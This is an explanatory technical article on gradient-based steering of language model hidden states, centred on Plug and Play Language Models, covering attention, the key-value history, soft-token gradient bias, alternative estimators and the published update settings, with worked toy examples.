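# Gradient-based steering of language model hidden states during decoding, and what it costs in fluency

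## What gradient steering is and what it acts on

Gradient steering controls the text a language model generates without retraining the model. During generation, a second, usually much smaller model scores how strongly the text shows a desired property, such as a topic or a positive tone. Before each new word, the method computes the gradient of that score with respect to the language model's internal numbers, called hidden states, and shifts them slightly in the direction that raises the score. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known version, PPLM, in *Plug and Play Language Models*.

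One of their demonstrations starts from the two words "The potato". Without steering, the language model GPT-2 wrote that potatoes and cauliflower were both in season, and recommended garlic mashed potatoes. When steered toward negative sentiment, it wrote that the potato "is a pretty bad idea" that can make you fat and even kill you. When steered toward science, it described harmful health effects and cited "researchers from Johns Hopkins University". The three cases used the same prefix and trained model and differed only in the objective.

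The science passage came from a step size of 0.01, which sets how far each update moves the model's internal states. Dathathri and colleagues ran the same prefix at nine step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.1. At the bottom of the range, the output is ordinary encyclopedia prose about an edible plant. Between 0.02 and 0.04, it fills with references to genes, research teams and electrons. At 0.05, it becomes the word "experiment" repeated over and over, which is one of the words on the list that defined the science topic. Steering added scientific vocabulary but did not improve accuracy. The output places the potato, a nightshade, in the carrot family at 0.0001 and in the onion family at 0.02.

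### How a transformer produces one token

GPT-2 is a transformer, the standard architecture for large language models. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and it generates them from left to right. The probability of a whole text is a product with one factor for each token:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Generation therefore comes down to computing one next-token distribution after another, and drawing a token from each.

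Each token in a language model's vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it (1,024 numbers in the GPT-2 model that PPLM used). To process a token, the model looks up this vector and passes it through a stack of blocks, each of which adds something to it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, give 12 to 96 blocks as a usual range, though some models have more. The vectors that the model computes inside these blocks are its hidden states.

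Within a block, the part that brings in context is attention. For each token the block computes three further vectors, by multiplying the token's hidden state with three learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. In formulas, with d for the length of the query and key vectors:

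score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

output for token i = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over all j ≤ i, where the αᵢⱼ are the normalised scores

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with an unfinished sentence, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". Attention at "it" gives high weight to both "chicken" and "road", since the pronoun could still refer to either.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as new tokens arrive, so software stores them instead of recomputing them at every step. PPLM changes this store, called the key-value history, because the past affects future predictions only through it. Changing it shifts what the model will generate next without altering the existing text. Dathathri and colleagues call the effect "gradual reinterpretations of the past".

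After the last block, a final matrix converts the hidden state into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. In *Large Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", and softmax gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

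The last step is to pick a token. Always taking the most probable one gives dull and repetitive text. Drawing at random from the full distribution spoils sentences, because a real vocabulary has many unlikely tokens that together come up too often. Top-k sampling is a compromise that keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws from those. With k = 2 in the toy example, only "all" and "the" remain, with probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43. PPLM's experiments used k = 10.

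### Gradients, the backward pass and frozen weights

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that enters a calculation. Each slope is the rate at which the result would change if that number rose slightly. Moving every number a short distance in proportion to its slope raises the result.

The toy vocabulary is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose the objective is the log probability of "your", which starts at 0.15. With softmax, the slope for the target word's logit is one minus its probability, and the slope for each other logit is minus that word's probability. That gives +0.85 for "your", −0.44 for "all", −0.33 for "the" and −0.08 for "that". Adding half of each slope to its logit and applying softmax again raises the probability of "your" from 0.15 to 0.24, lowers "all" to 0.38 and "the" to 0.30, and barely changes "that". The words keep the same ranking, but a random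 draw will now pick "your" more often.

PPLM follows the slopes back past the logits, through the blocks, to the stored keys and values that the logits depend on. The ordinary computation, from tokens to logits and on to the attribute score, is a forward pass. A backward pass goes through the same stages in reverse. At each stage it multiplies the slopes found so far by the slopes of that stage (the chain rule of calculus), until it has a slope for each key and value that the method may change. A later section explains how PPLM turns those slopes into an update and how often it repeats the update for one token.

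Training uses the same backward pass for a different purpose. It computes a loss, the negative log probability of the word that actually came next in the training text, and uses the gradients of that loss to make a small change to the model's weights. Jurafsky and Martin describe training as adjusting all the weights, including the embeddings.

Gradient steering changes a set of temporary vectors that belong to one piece of text and leaves the model's weights frozen. The gradient passes through the matrices that produce queries, keys, values and logits but does not update them. The steering therefore does not carry over to a new text, and a step size of zero gives the unmodified model. In contrast, fine-tuning changes the weights, prompting changes only the input, and a fixed steering vector adds a direction computed in advance, so it needs no gradient during generation.

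Freezing the large model also leaves few parameters to train. The GPT-2 in these experiments has 345 million parameters, while PPLM's sentiment scorer is a single layer with 1,025 parameters for each class. PPLM's topic scorers are word lists and need no training.

### The target distribution

Write x for a text and a for the wanted attribute. The user would like samples from p(x|a), the distribution of texts that have the attribute. Bayes' rule gives it as p(x) · p(a|x) / p(a), and since p(a) is the same whatever the text,

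p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

The unmodified language model supplies p(x), the probability of the text as ordinary language, which reflects its grammar, sense and continuity with the prefix. The attribute model supplies p(a|x), the probability that a given text has the attribute. The attribute model can be tiny because judging whether a text has an attribute is easier than writing one that does. Uber's *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), the researchers' plain-language account, makes this argument using the example of political speech.

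Some invented numbers show how the product behaves. Suppose a recipe for mashed potatoes has p(x) = 10⁻²⁰ and a 0.01 probability of being about science, which gives a product of 10⁻²². A sentence on potato genetics has a lower p(x), 10⁻²¹, but a 0.9 probability of being about science, so its product is 9 × 10⁻²², nine times the recipe's. The word "experiment" repeated thirty times has the highest probability of being about science, 0.99, but its p(x) is 10⁻⁴⁰, so its product is about 10⁻⁴⁰, far below the other two.

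Such a product is easy to compute for a finished text, but it is hard to sample texts in proportion to it. The obvious method is to generate passages from the unmodified model and discard those that lack the attribute, but Uber objects that this could take exponentially long. PPLM's own experiments suggest this objection is overstated for broad topics, since annotators judged 11.1 percent of unsteered passages, or about one in nine, to be on the requested topic. The objection is stronger when attributes are rare or a user wants several at once. If two independent attributes each appeared in one passage in nine, only one passage in 81 would have both.

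PPLM follows gradients toward the target attribute instead of sampling until a text happens to have it, so it is important to follow both factors. Without p(x), nothing in the objective favours readable text. Attribute models are trained on ordinary writing, such as the film reviews used for PPLM's sentiment classifier. Their scores on strings unlike that writing are unconstrained, and gradient ascent will find the strings that score high. Uber gives "great great great great great" as an example of what optimising positivity alone produces. A classifier that averages over the tokens, as PPLM's does, can rate this string as very positive, though no reader would take it for a good review.

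To stay close to p(x), PPLM penalizes KL divergence (defined below) and blends the steered and unmodified next-token distributions. Both methods were in use when the potato passage broke down into "experiment", so they can fail when the step is large enough. The series has only one passage for each step size, which is too few to determine the step size at which they start to fail.

### The origin in image generation

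The factorisation and the remedy both came from work on images. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) combined a generator network that can draw many kinds of image with a "condition" network that scores the result, such as a classifier for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet photos. "Plug and play" means that the condition network can be replaced. An earlier generator of the same family, trained on ImageNet, drew ballrooms and jail cells when researchers plugged in a classifier of places, without retraining the generator.

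Their procedure changes an image x in small steps toward a chosen class y:

x ← x + ε₁ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + noise

The ε₁ term moves the image toward a generic-looking picture, the ε₂ term moves it toward higher classifier confidence, and the noise encourages variety among the results. When ε₁ and the noise are both zero, the formula describes several older methods that had produced fooling examples, which are images that a classifier labels with high confidence but people cannot recognise. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the search worked badly on raw pixels and better on a generator's compressed internal features, which makes PPLM's choice to work on hidden states rather than on the words themselves seem like a natural next step.

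PPLM applied the idea to text in December 2019, replacing the image generator with GPT-2. The image method revises a complete picture many times, whereas PPLM adjusts the key-value history before sampling each token and doesn't revise the token afterwards. PPLM's update also has no noise term, so the only randomness comes from sampling the token. The image procedure was already an approximation of a Langevin sampler, which provably draws from its target distribution under the right conditions, and PPLM is a step further from that sampler. It is therefore safer to treat p(x|a) as PPLM's target than as the distribution it samples from.

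### Three measures of drift and quality

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a steered distribution P and an unmodified distribution Q over the same vocabulary,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · ln( P(w) / Q(w) )

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. In the toy example, the step that raised the probability of "your" from 0.15 to 0.24 gives a KL divergence of about 0.03. A much larger step that left "all", "the", "your" and "that" at 0.05, 0.03, 0.90 and 0.02 would give about 1.4. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value.

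Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a given language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. Equivalently, for a text of n tokens, it is the n-th root of the inverse of the text's probability. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the inverse is 64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had faced four equally likely choices at each token. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable, which is only a rough sign of quality. A loop of one repeated word can have very low perplexity, because after a few repeats the next is easy to predict. Jurafsky and Martin also warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. Dathathri and colleagues scored their GPT-2 passages with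 the older GPT model, so GPT-2 did not score its own text.

Distinct n-gram scores detect repetition that perplexity can miss. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and each score is the number of different n-grams in a text divided by the total number of n-grams. Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3 use runs of one, two and three tokens. If each word is one token, "The potato is the potato" has three different words out of five (0.6), three different pairs out of four (0.75) and three different triples out of three (1.0). "Great great great great great" scores 0.2, 0.25 and 0.33.

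Papers calculate these scores slightly differently. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), which PPLM cites for them, divides the number of different pairs by the number of words, which would make the second Dist-2 score 0.2. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) divides by the number of n-grams, as here.

A bigger problem is that longer texts reuse common words, so their scores fall even when the writing is no more monotonous. In *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) drew sets of 2,000 sentences of various lengths from one fixed word distribution, and the score dropped sharply as the sentences got longer. Scores also fall as more text is pooled. The PPLM comparison used several passages per prefix from PPLM but only one from the rival model CTRL, and Dathathri and colleagues attribute CTRL's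 higher distinct scores to that difference.

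## Choosing an objective and getting its gradient past discrete tokens

Gradients work only on values that can change by small amounts, but a vocabulary has entries for "good" and "great" with nothing between them. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) notes that because text is a discrete sequence, the gradient of its probability is not well defined.

A backward pass that starts from a score of the text can't carry a useful gradient through the step that draws a token, so none reaches the layers before it. In the toy vocabulary, the four probabilities can be laid end to end between 0 and 1. "All" covers 0 to 0.44, "the" 0.44 to 0.77, "your" 0.77 to 0.92, and "that" the rest. A random number of 0.70 gives "the". If an update raises the logit of "your" by a tiny amount, the boundaries shift slightly but 0.70 still gives "the", so the slope of the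 outcome is zero. The larger step from the previous section moves the range of "the" to between 0.38 and 0.68, so 0.70 now gives "your". Somewhere along that step the token switches abruptly, and the slope is undefined there.

Embeddings, hidden states and logits are lists of numbers that can be changed by small amounts. Steering methods adjust these numbers, which in turn affect which tokens are chosen. Some methods, such as *COLD Decoding* (2022), represent a whole passage as logits and revise it, as a later section covers. Steering hidden states requires either an objective whose gradient reaches them without passing through token sampling, or a substitute for sampling that gradients can pass through.

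### Word lists

PPLM's simplest objective avoids the problem entirely. The user supplies a list of words w₁, …, wₖ that stand for a topic, and the objective is the log of their total probability as the next token:

log p(a|x) = log( p(w₁) + … + p(wₖ) )

Softmax makes each next-token probability a smooth function of the logits, so backpropagation can carry the gradient to the key-value history before the next token is chosen.

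Suppose the list contains "your" and "that", with a total probability S of 0.23. The objective's slope with respect to a listed word's logit is p(1 − S)/S, where p is the word's probability, and for any other word it is −p. That gives +0.50 for "your", +0.27 for "that", −0.44 for "all" and −0.33 for "the". "Your" gets nearly twice the push of "that" because it was already nearly twice as probable. The objective does not rank the listed words, so it favours whichever one the context already makes likely. This probably partly explains why the potato passage kept returning to "experiment" instead of using more of the science list.

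Dathathri and colleagues took their word lists from Enchanted Learning, a website of teaching materials. The science list has 48 words, including "genetics" and "telescope" but also "control", "fact" and "scale". A list doesn't specify which sense of a word fits the topic. When Dathathri and colleagues steered the prefix "The pizza" toward the topic of space, GPT-2 generated text about a restaurant with "seating space with space to accommodate two additional space spaces".

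Even so, PPLM also makes related words outside the list more likely, because it changes the key-value history. In one passage steered toward science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws". Weighted decoding multiplies the listed words' probabilities directly and leaves the hidden states alone, so it cannot make related words more likely in this way. Annotators judged 35.7 percent of its passages to be on topic, compared with 47.8 percent for PPLM, although PPLM's figure also includes the benefit of reranking (generating several samples and keeping the one that scores highest).

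The objective also rewards a listed word at every position, although the user wants one only now and then. Dathathri and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing each gradient by the largest gradient size seen so far in the passage, rather than by its own size. The gradient is small where a listed word would be out of place, and this division keeps it small.

### A classifier and the soft token

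Sentiment is harder to capture in a list, so for that PPLM uses a trained classifier, which Dathathri and colleagues call a discriminator. The frozen language model reads a text, the method averages the last layer's hidden states over all the tokens, and one linear layer turns the average into class probabilities:

p(a|x) = softmax(W h̄ + b), where h̄ is the average hidden state

The training data for sentiment is SST-5, a set of film-review sentences in five grades from very negative to very positive.

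Such a small classifier is not very accurate on this task. *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (Madotto, Ishii and colleagues, 2020) trained the same design on the hidden states of DialoGPT, a conversational model. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100, was 77.68 on the SST-5 training data but 47.01 on the test data, where the best published system reached 55.50. On news topics it scored 90.65. The sentiment gradient therefore comes from a classifier that mislabels many sentences it has not seen. Confusing "positive" with "very positive" would do little harm, since the gradient would still point in the right direction, but the F1 score does not separate those mistakes from worse ones.

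The word list needed only the next token's probabilities, but the classifier takes hidden states as input. The most important of these is the next token's, which does not exist until the model has processed that token. PPLM's objective is therefore the classifier's log probability for the text so far plus one more token, so the gradient must again pass through the sampling of that token.

One way out would be to choose whichever token scores highest, but Dathathri and colleagues reject this because it limits variety and can lead to degenerate text. They aim instead to shift the next-token distribution so that a draw from it scores higher on average. To get a gradient for that, they feed the model a soft token, the average of all the token embeddings weighted by probability:

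s = Σ p(w) E(w)

In the toy case, s is 0.44 times the embedding of "all", plus 0.33 times that of "the", 0.15 times that of "your" and 0.08 times that of "that". The language model processes s as if it were the embedding of a real token, and the classifier averages the resulting hidden state with the others. Every stage is now differentiable, so the gradient passes from the score back through s to the probabilities, the logits, and the keys and values. PPLM then discards s and draws a real token from the updated distribution.

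PPLM discards the soft vector after using it to compute the gradient, so its text contains only real tokens. *CoTS* (2026), which concerns models that reason in soft tokens, warns that repeatedly feeding such vectors into a frozen model can make its internal representations drift and its output unstable or repetitive. PPLM prevents that error from accumulating from one token to the next, but each gradient still depends on how the model responds to a vector that corresponds to no word.

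### Why the soft-token estimate is biased

Dathathri and colleagues call the soft token's result "(a biased) estimate". They want the average score of the possible next tokens, Σ p(w) f(E(w)), but compute the score of the average embedding, f(Σ p(w) E(w)). Here f is the whole computation from an embedding to the final score. The two quantities are equal if f is linear, but a transformer with a classifier on top is far from linear.

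A small example shows how much this can matter. Let each embedding be a single number, with "freezing" at −1 and "boiling" at +1, and let the score of a point e be 0.9 − 0.8e², which is highest for moderate temperatures. Each token alone scores 0.1. If "freezing" has a probability of 0.8 and "boiling" 0.2, the soft token lies at −0.6 and scores 0.61. Gradient ascent evens out the probabilities until the soft token lies at 0 and scores 0.90. But when the method then draws "freezing" or "boiling", the score is 0.1, the same as without steering, because neither token has the embedding that scored 0.90.

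The problem remains after adding a word that really is moderate, "mild", with a score of 0. The next table gives the slopes with respect to each token's logit, first for the true average score and then for the soft-token estimate.

| | freezing | mild | boiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Score of the token alone | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Slope of the true average score | −0.056 | +0.072 | −0.016 |
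| Slope from the soft token | −0.28 | +0.04 | +0.24 |

The true gradient raises "mild" and lowers both "freezing" and "boiling". The soft-token gradient raises "boiling" six times as strongly as "mild", because raising "boiling" is the fastest way to move the average away from "freezing".

Two studies of soft tokens measured something close to this failure in real models. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on competition mathematics and recorded nearly a million steps. At each step they compared the model's prediction after a soft token with its predictions after the most probable token alone and after the second most probable token alone. The soft-token prediction was nearly identical to the prediction from the most probable token, and often as different as possible from the prediction from the second.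 When they fixed the mixture weights at 0.6 and 0.4, traces of both tokens grew through the first two or three layers, and then the token weighted 0.6 dominated.

Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, tested frozen diffusion models, which fill in many masked positions at once. Their soft tokens also mix in the mask embedding. In all four models, the prediction after a soft token was much closer to the normalised geometric mean of the separate predictions than to their ordinary average (for LLaDA, the distances were 0.041 and 0.210). A geometric mean gives a low value to any outcome that one of the separate predictions makes very unlikely.

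The two results differ on what a model does with a mixture, but neither shows it computing the average of the outcomes, which an unbiased estimate would require. Both studies measured predictions, not gradients, so they don't show how often PPLM's updates point the wrong way. The bias should be small when one token holds nearly all the probability, since the soft token is then almost a real one. It should be worst when several very different continuations are about equally likely, which is also when steering can change the text most.

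### Other ways to estimate the gradient

Computing the exact gradient requires scoring every possible token separately and summing the results. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, call this impractical when the scorer is a neural network. For GPT-2, each update would take about 50,000 runs of the scorer. The alternatives estimate the gradient from a single run.

REINFORCE draws one token, scores it, and multiplies the score by the slopes of that token's log probability. This gradient estimate is unbiased and needs no backward pass through the scorer, but it is noisy. In the example with three words, the slope for "mild" is −0.01 in nine draws out of ten and +0.81 in the tenth. The average is the correct +0.072, but most single updates push slightly in the wrong direction. Training a network involves so many updates that the noise can average out, whereas PPLM makes only 3 to 10 for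 each token.

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced the draw with a smooth imitation. Their method adds random noise gᵢ, from a particular distribution called the Gumbel, to each log probability, divides by a temperature τ and applies softmax:

yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

At a low temperature, y puts almost all its weight on one token, and across many draws each token gets that weight about as often as ordinary sampling would pick it. At a high temperature, y approaches an even mixture of all tokens. Lower temperatures reduce the bias but increase the noise, as *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) also reports. Some bias remains at any temperature above zero because the scorer still receives a mixture.

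The straight-through estimate feeds the scorer a real token on the forward pass, then computes the backward pass as though the token had been the smooth distribution. *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (2021) applies this to text. The scorer never receives a point between words, which removes one source of nonsense, but the slopes are still wrong. In the "mild" example they average out to exactly the soft-token slopes, including the large push toward "boiling". ReinMax, a refinement, combines the slopes at pairs of tokens and would recover the true gradient in that example, because the score there is a simple quadratic. However, its estimates are noisier. Wang and Bui measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through on the same small image model.

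| Estimate | What the scorer receives | Bias | Noise | Cost of one estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sum | every token in turn | none | none | one run per vocabulary entry |
| Soft token | the average embedding | yes | none | one forward and one backward pass |
| REINFORCE | one drawn token | none | high | one forward pass, but many draws needed |
| Gumbel-softmax | a random mixture | yes, less at low temperature | more at low temperature | one forward and one backward pass |
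| Straight-through | one drawn token | yes | low | one forward and one backward pass |

Jang and colleagues compared several of these by training networks to complete the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. With variables of ten categories each, the error was 73.1 for REINFORCE, 61.8 for straight-through and 59.0 for Gumbel-softmax. The two biased but less noisy estimators beat the unbiased REINFORCE, even though a full training run gave its noise a chance to average out. Dathathri and colleagues decided against REINFORCE and Gumbel-softmax because they expected both to slow convergence. They offer no measurements, but the assumption is reasonable given how few updates each token gets. The digit experiments used ten categories where GPT-2 has about 50,000, so they are weak evidence of how large the bias would be in text.

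### Objectives that read hidden states directly

Another kind of objective skips the next token altogether and scores the hidden states as they are. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, call their version K-Steering. They train a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units to recognise several attributes from the hidden state at one layer of the language model. During generation they move the hidden states a to lower a loss L:

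L = −(mean score of the wanted classes) + (mean score of the classes to avoid)

a ← a − α · ∂L/∂a

The backward pass runs only through the small classifier, not the language model. It doesn't cross a sampling step, so no soft token is needed.

K-Steering relies on the classifier's non-linear hidden layers to make the steering direction depend on the current hidden state. With a purely linear classifier, the gradient of a class score would be the same vector at every hidden state, and K-Steering would reduce to adding a fixed steering vector.

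Oozeer and colleagues tested this on three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, with six conversational tones and ten styles of debate. They mainly compared K-Steering with fixed steering vectors, which they averaged to steer toward several attributes at once. For each method, they searched for the largest step size at which another language model still judged the output coherent. They measured success by how much steering raised the probability that a separate classifier on the last layer gave to the wanted attributes. On OLMo-2-7B, K-Steering raised it by 0.37 for one tone, 0.21 for two and 0.09 for three, while the fixed vectors raised it by 0.11, 0.13 and 0.04. K-Steering was ahead in 14 of the 15 comparisons in their table, although their text describes it as ahead in all of them. The exception was two tones on Mistral-7B, where the averaged vectors gained 0.12 and K-Steering 0.09.

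That measure also reads hidden states, so a method that optimises hidden states can raise the score without noticeably changing the text. Oozeer and colleagues therefore used a language model to judge the text itself in the 15 cases where the classifier showed the largest differences. Its judgments matched the classifier's in ten. In the five cases with three attributes, the language model's judgments favoured the averaged vectors three times, so the evidence that K-Steering combines many attributes well is weaker than the classifier figures suggest.

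K-Steering trains its classifier on the hidden state at the final position of a text but applies it at every position. The best step size also depends heavily on the layer. In one test it was 0.7 for layer 4 and 25 for layer 27, so a step size that works at one layer is little help in choosing one for another.

### Combining objectives

Since the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, combining objectives is mechanically easy. The usual recipe adds the log scores, with a weight λ for each:

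λ₁ log p(a₁|x) + λ₂ log p(a₂|x) + …

Reversing the sign of an attribute's term steers the text away from that attribute, as PPLM does with toxic language. With all weights equal to one, the sum of the attributes' log probabilities is the log probability that the text has every attribute, provided the attributes are independent given the text. This assumption is mild for a finished text but can fail badly for an unfinished one. For example, an opening line might lead to a comic story half the time and a tragic one half the time, but never to both. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.25 for a story that is both, when the correct probability is zero.

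With word lists for two topics, the objective can either merge the lists or score each one separately. Suppose the politics words have a total probability of 0.09 and the space words 0.01. Merging the lists gives log(0.09 + 0.01), and a small increase in either total raises this objective by about ten times as much. Politics words alone can satisfy it, so the text may never mention space. Adding separate logs gives log 0.09 + log 0.01, which rises by about 11 times a small increase in the politics total and about 100 times a small increase in the space total. The separate version therefore pushes hardest toward the topic whose words are less probable.

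Dathathri and colleagues combined up to four objectives, such as positive sentiment with words about winter, politics and kitchens. When they combined politics and space, GPT-2 wrote about a poor man who leaves for a star system and later has to come back. They present these passages as inspiration for writers and report no success rates for them.

A combined objective also depends on the accuracy of each predictor in it. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) generated a second line to follow the first line of each of Shakespeare's 154 closing couplets. The new line had to follow the metre, rhyme and end a sentence, and they built a separate predictor for each requirement. FUDGE uses no gradient. It multiplies the probabilities of the 200 most likely next tokens by the predictors' outputs, and it met all three requirements 44 percent of the time. PPLM, given the same requirements, never did.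 Yang and Klein found that PPLM's predictors for metre and rhyme were very poor, and they suspect that this information is hard to extract from GPT-2's last layer. FUDGE's predictors read the text itself. A classifier on hidden states is therefore worth testing on held-out text before it is used for steering, because its gradient cannot supply information that the classifier lacks.

### Scoring unfinished text

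Many scorers are trained only on complete texts, but during generation they have to score incomplete ones. A sentence classifier would rate a review that begins "The plot is thin and the acting is wooden, and yet" as negative, although the next words will probably be praise. If the user wants a positive review, the gradient may steer the model away from a good opening.

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proved a strong version of this for reward models, which are scorers that learn from pairs of answers which of the two people prefer. If the training pairs contain only full answers, the training loss does not constrain the scores of partial ones. In the paper's extreme example, a reward model gives zero to every unfinished text and assigns its whole score at the last token. This model fits the training data perfectly but offers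 no guidance until the answer is complete.

The theorem describes what training permits, but real scorers usually generalize somewhat from full texts to partial ones. PPLM's classifier is more constrained than a general reward model because its score depends on the average of all the tokens' hidden states, whether the review is full or partial. It still scores only the text so far, however, while the user cares about the finished text.

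Yang and Klein fix this in FUDGE by training the scorer on every prefix of each example, labelled with the attribute of the finished text. The scorer then estimates where an opening is likely to lead. When steered toward space, their system wrote of a "mysterious ship". "Ship" was not on its word list, but the phrase led naturally to "Earth", which was. PPLM's objective extends only one token ahead and has no term for such preparation. Rashid and colleagues train reward models on prefixes in a similar way. They show that, with enough data, the difference between two prefixes' scores reflects how often full answers that continue the first beat those that continue the second.

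*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes a different target, the score of the best possible completion. An opening then rates highly if it has even one excellent continuation, however unlikely the language model is to generate it. The likely outcome seems a safer guide than the best one for a method that samples its tokens and never revises them.

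## Updating the hidden states for each new token

Once the user has chosen an objective, PPLM follows its gradient in the same short loop for every token it generates.

### The loop for one token

Let H be the key-value history of every token except the latest one. ΔH is the change that PPLM will add to it, with one number for each stored key and value. To generate the next token, PPLM takes these steps:

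1. Run the unmodified model on the text so far and keep its next-token distribution for comparison.
2. Set every number in ΔH to zero.
3. Run a forward pass on the latest token, with H + ΔH as its history, to get a next-token distribution.
4. Score that distribution with the word list or the classifier.
5. Run a backward pass from the score to ΔH, which gives a slope for every number in ΔH.
6. Move ΔH a small distance along those slopes.
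7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until ΔH has had m updates.
8. Run a final forward pass with H + ΔH and draw the next token from the result.
9. Add the token to the text, keep the changed history, and start again.

Two safeguards, a KL penalty in the score and a blend just before sampling, use the distribution from step 1. The next section explains both.

Step 9 makes the changes accumulate. PPLM resets ΔH to zero for each token, but then adds the updated ΔH to a history that earlier updates have already shifted. The unmodified model in step 1 recomputes its history from the actual tokens each time, so that history contains no shifts. By the end of a passage, the two histories can differ considerably even though they represent the same text.

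In step 4, Uber AI's released script, *run pplm*, also drops any listed word that the tokenizer splits into several tokens, so a long list of rare technical terms may leave far fewer words for steering than the user supplied. With a classifier, the script feeds the soft token to the model together with the unmodified history and blocks the gradient through the hidden states of the tokens already written. The gradient can therefore reach ΔH only through the next-token probabilities, so it does not favor changes to the stored vectors that would improve the classifier's score without affecting the choice of words.

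### What a shift in the history does

Shifting the stored keys and values has a lasting effect, because later tokens attend to them and each new token's own keys and values depend on what it attends to. Changing the logits instead would affect only the sampling of the current token.

Updates to keys and values have different effects. Suppose the latest token's query gives scores of 1 and 0 to two earlier tokens, so attention weights them 0.73 and 0.27. If an update raises the second token's score to 0.5 by changing its key, the weights become 0.62 and 0.38, and the model draws more on that token. Updating the second token's value instead changes the information the model takes from that token, but not the weights.

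The 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 has 24 layers, each with 1,024 numbers for a token's key and 1,024 for its value, which gives 49,152 adjustable numbers for every token in the history. Normally these numbers constrain one another, because each layer's keys and values are computed from the output of the layer below. PPLM shifts every layer separately, so H + ΔH is generally a history that no sequence of tokens would produce. The model was not trained on such histories, which is a good reason to keep the steps small.

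### The length of a step

Write g for the gradient that step 5 produces and ‖g‖ for its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The update is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

where α is the step size and γ sets how strongly the update corrects for the length of the gradient. The step itself has length α · ‖g‖^(1−γ). With γ = 0, it is proportional to the gradient. With γ = 1, it is always exactly α, so only the gradient's direction matters. With γ = 1.5, it is α divided by the square root of ‖g‖, so a longer gradient gives a shorter step.

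For α = 0.01 and ‖g‖ = 5, the step has length 0.01 when γ = 1 and about 0.0045 when γ = 1.5. If ‖g‖ is only 0.01, the step is still 0.01 when γ = 1 but grows to 0.1 when γ = 1.5. With γ = 1.5, the update is therefore largest where the gradient gives the weakest signal about which direction to move.

This problem doesn't arise with word lists because PPLM divides their gradients by M^γ, where M is the largest gradient length so far in the passage. The step then has length α · ‖g‖ / M^γ. The next table uses α = 0.01 and M = 5.

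| Gradient length | γ = 1, own length | γ = 1.5, own length | γ = 1.5, largest so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.000009 |

Dathathri and colleagues rely on the gradient being small where a listed word would be out of place, but the objective does not guarantee this. The slopes for the listed words' logits add up to 1 − S, where S is the words' total probability. In the toy example with "your" and "that", S was 0.23 and the slopes added up to 0.77. If S were 0.001, they would add up to 0.999. The push on the logits is therefore near its strongest when the listed words are least likely. The gradient at the keys and values could still be small if changing the history has little effect on those logits at that position, but this would have to be measured, and the PPLM paper gives no gradient lengths.

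The running maximum M limits the size of each step, which cannot exceed α/√M when γ = 1.5. Since M never decreases during a passage, one large gradient near the start also weakens every later update.

PPLM computes a separate gradient length for each layer, covering its keys and values together. If one layer's gradient has length 5 and another's has length 0.05, a single length for the whole model with γ = 1 would move the first layer by about 0.01 and the second by 0.0001. With separate lengths, both move by 0.01. With γ = 1.5 and each layer's own current length, the second layer moves by 0.045, ten times as far as the first. Because layers are scaled differently, the combined step no longer follows the true gradient. It still raises the objective if α is small enough, since each layer moves in the direction of its own gradient.

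### The published settings

Dathathri and colleagues used one group of settings for word lists and another for classifiers:

| Objective | m | α | γ | History updated | Divide by | Passages kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic (word list) | 3 | 0.01 | 1.5 | five recent tokens | largest gradient so far | best 3 of 10 |
| Sentiment (classifier) | 10 | 0.03 | 1 | all tokens | current gradient | best 1 of 10 |
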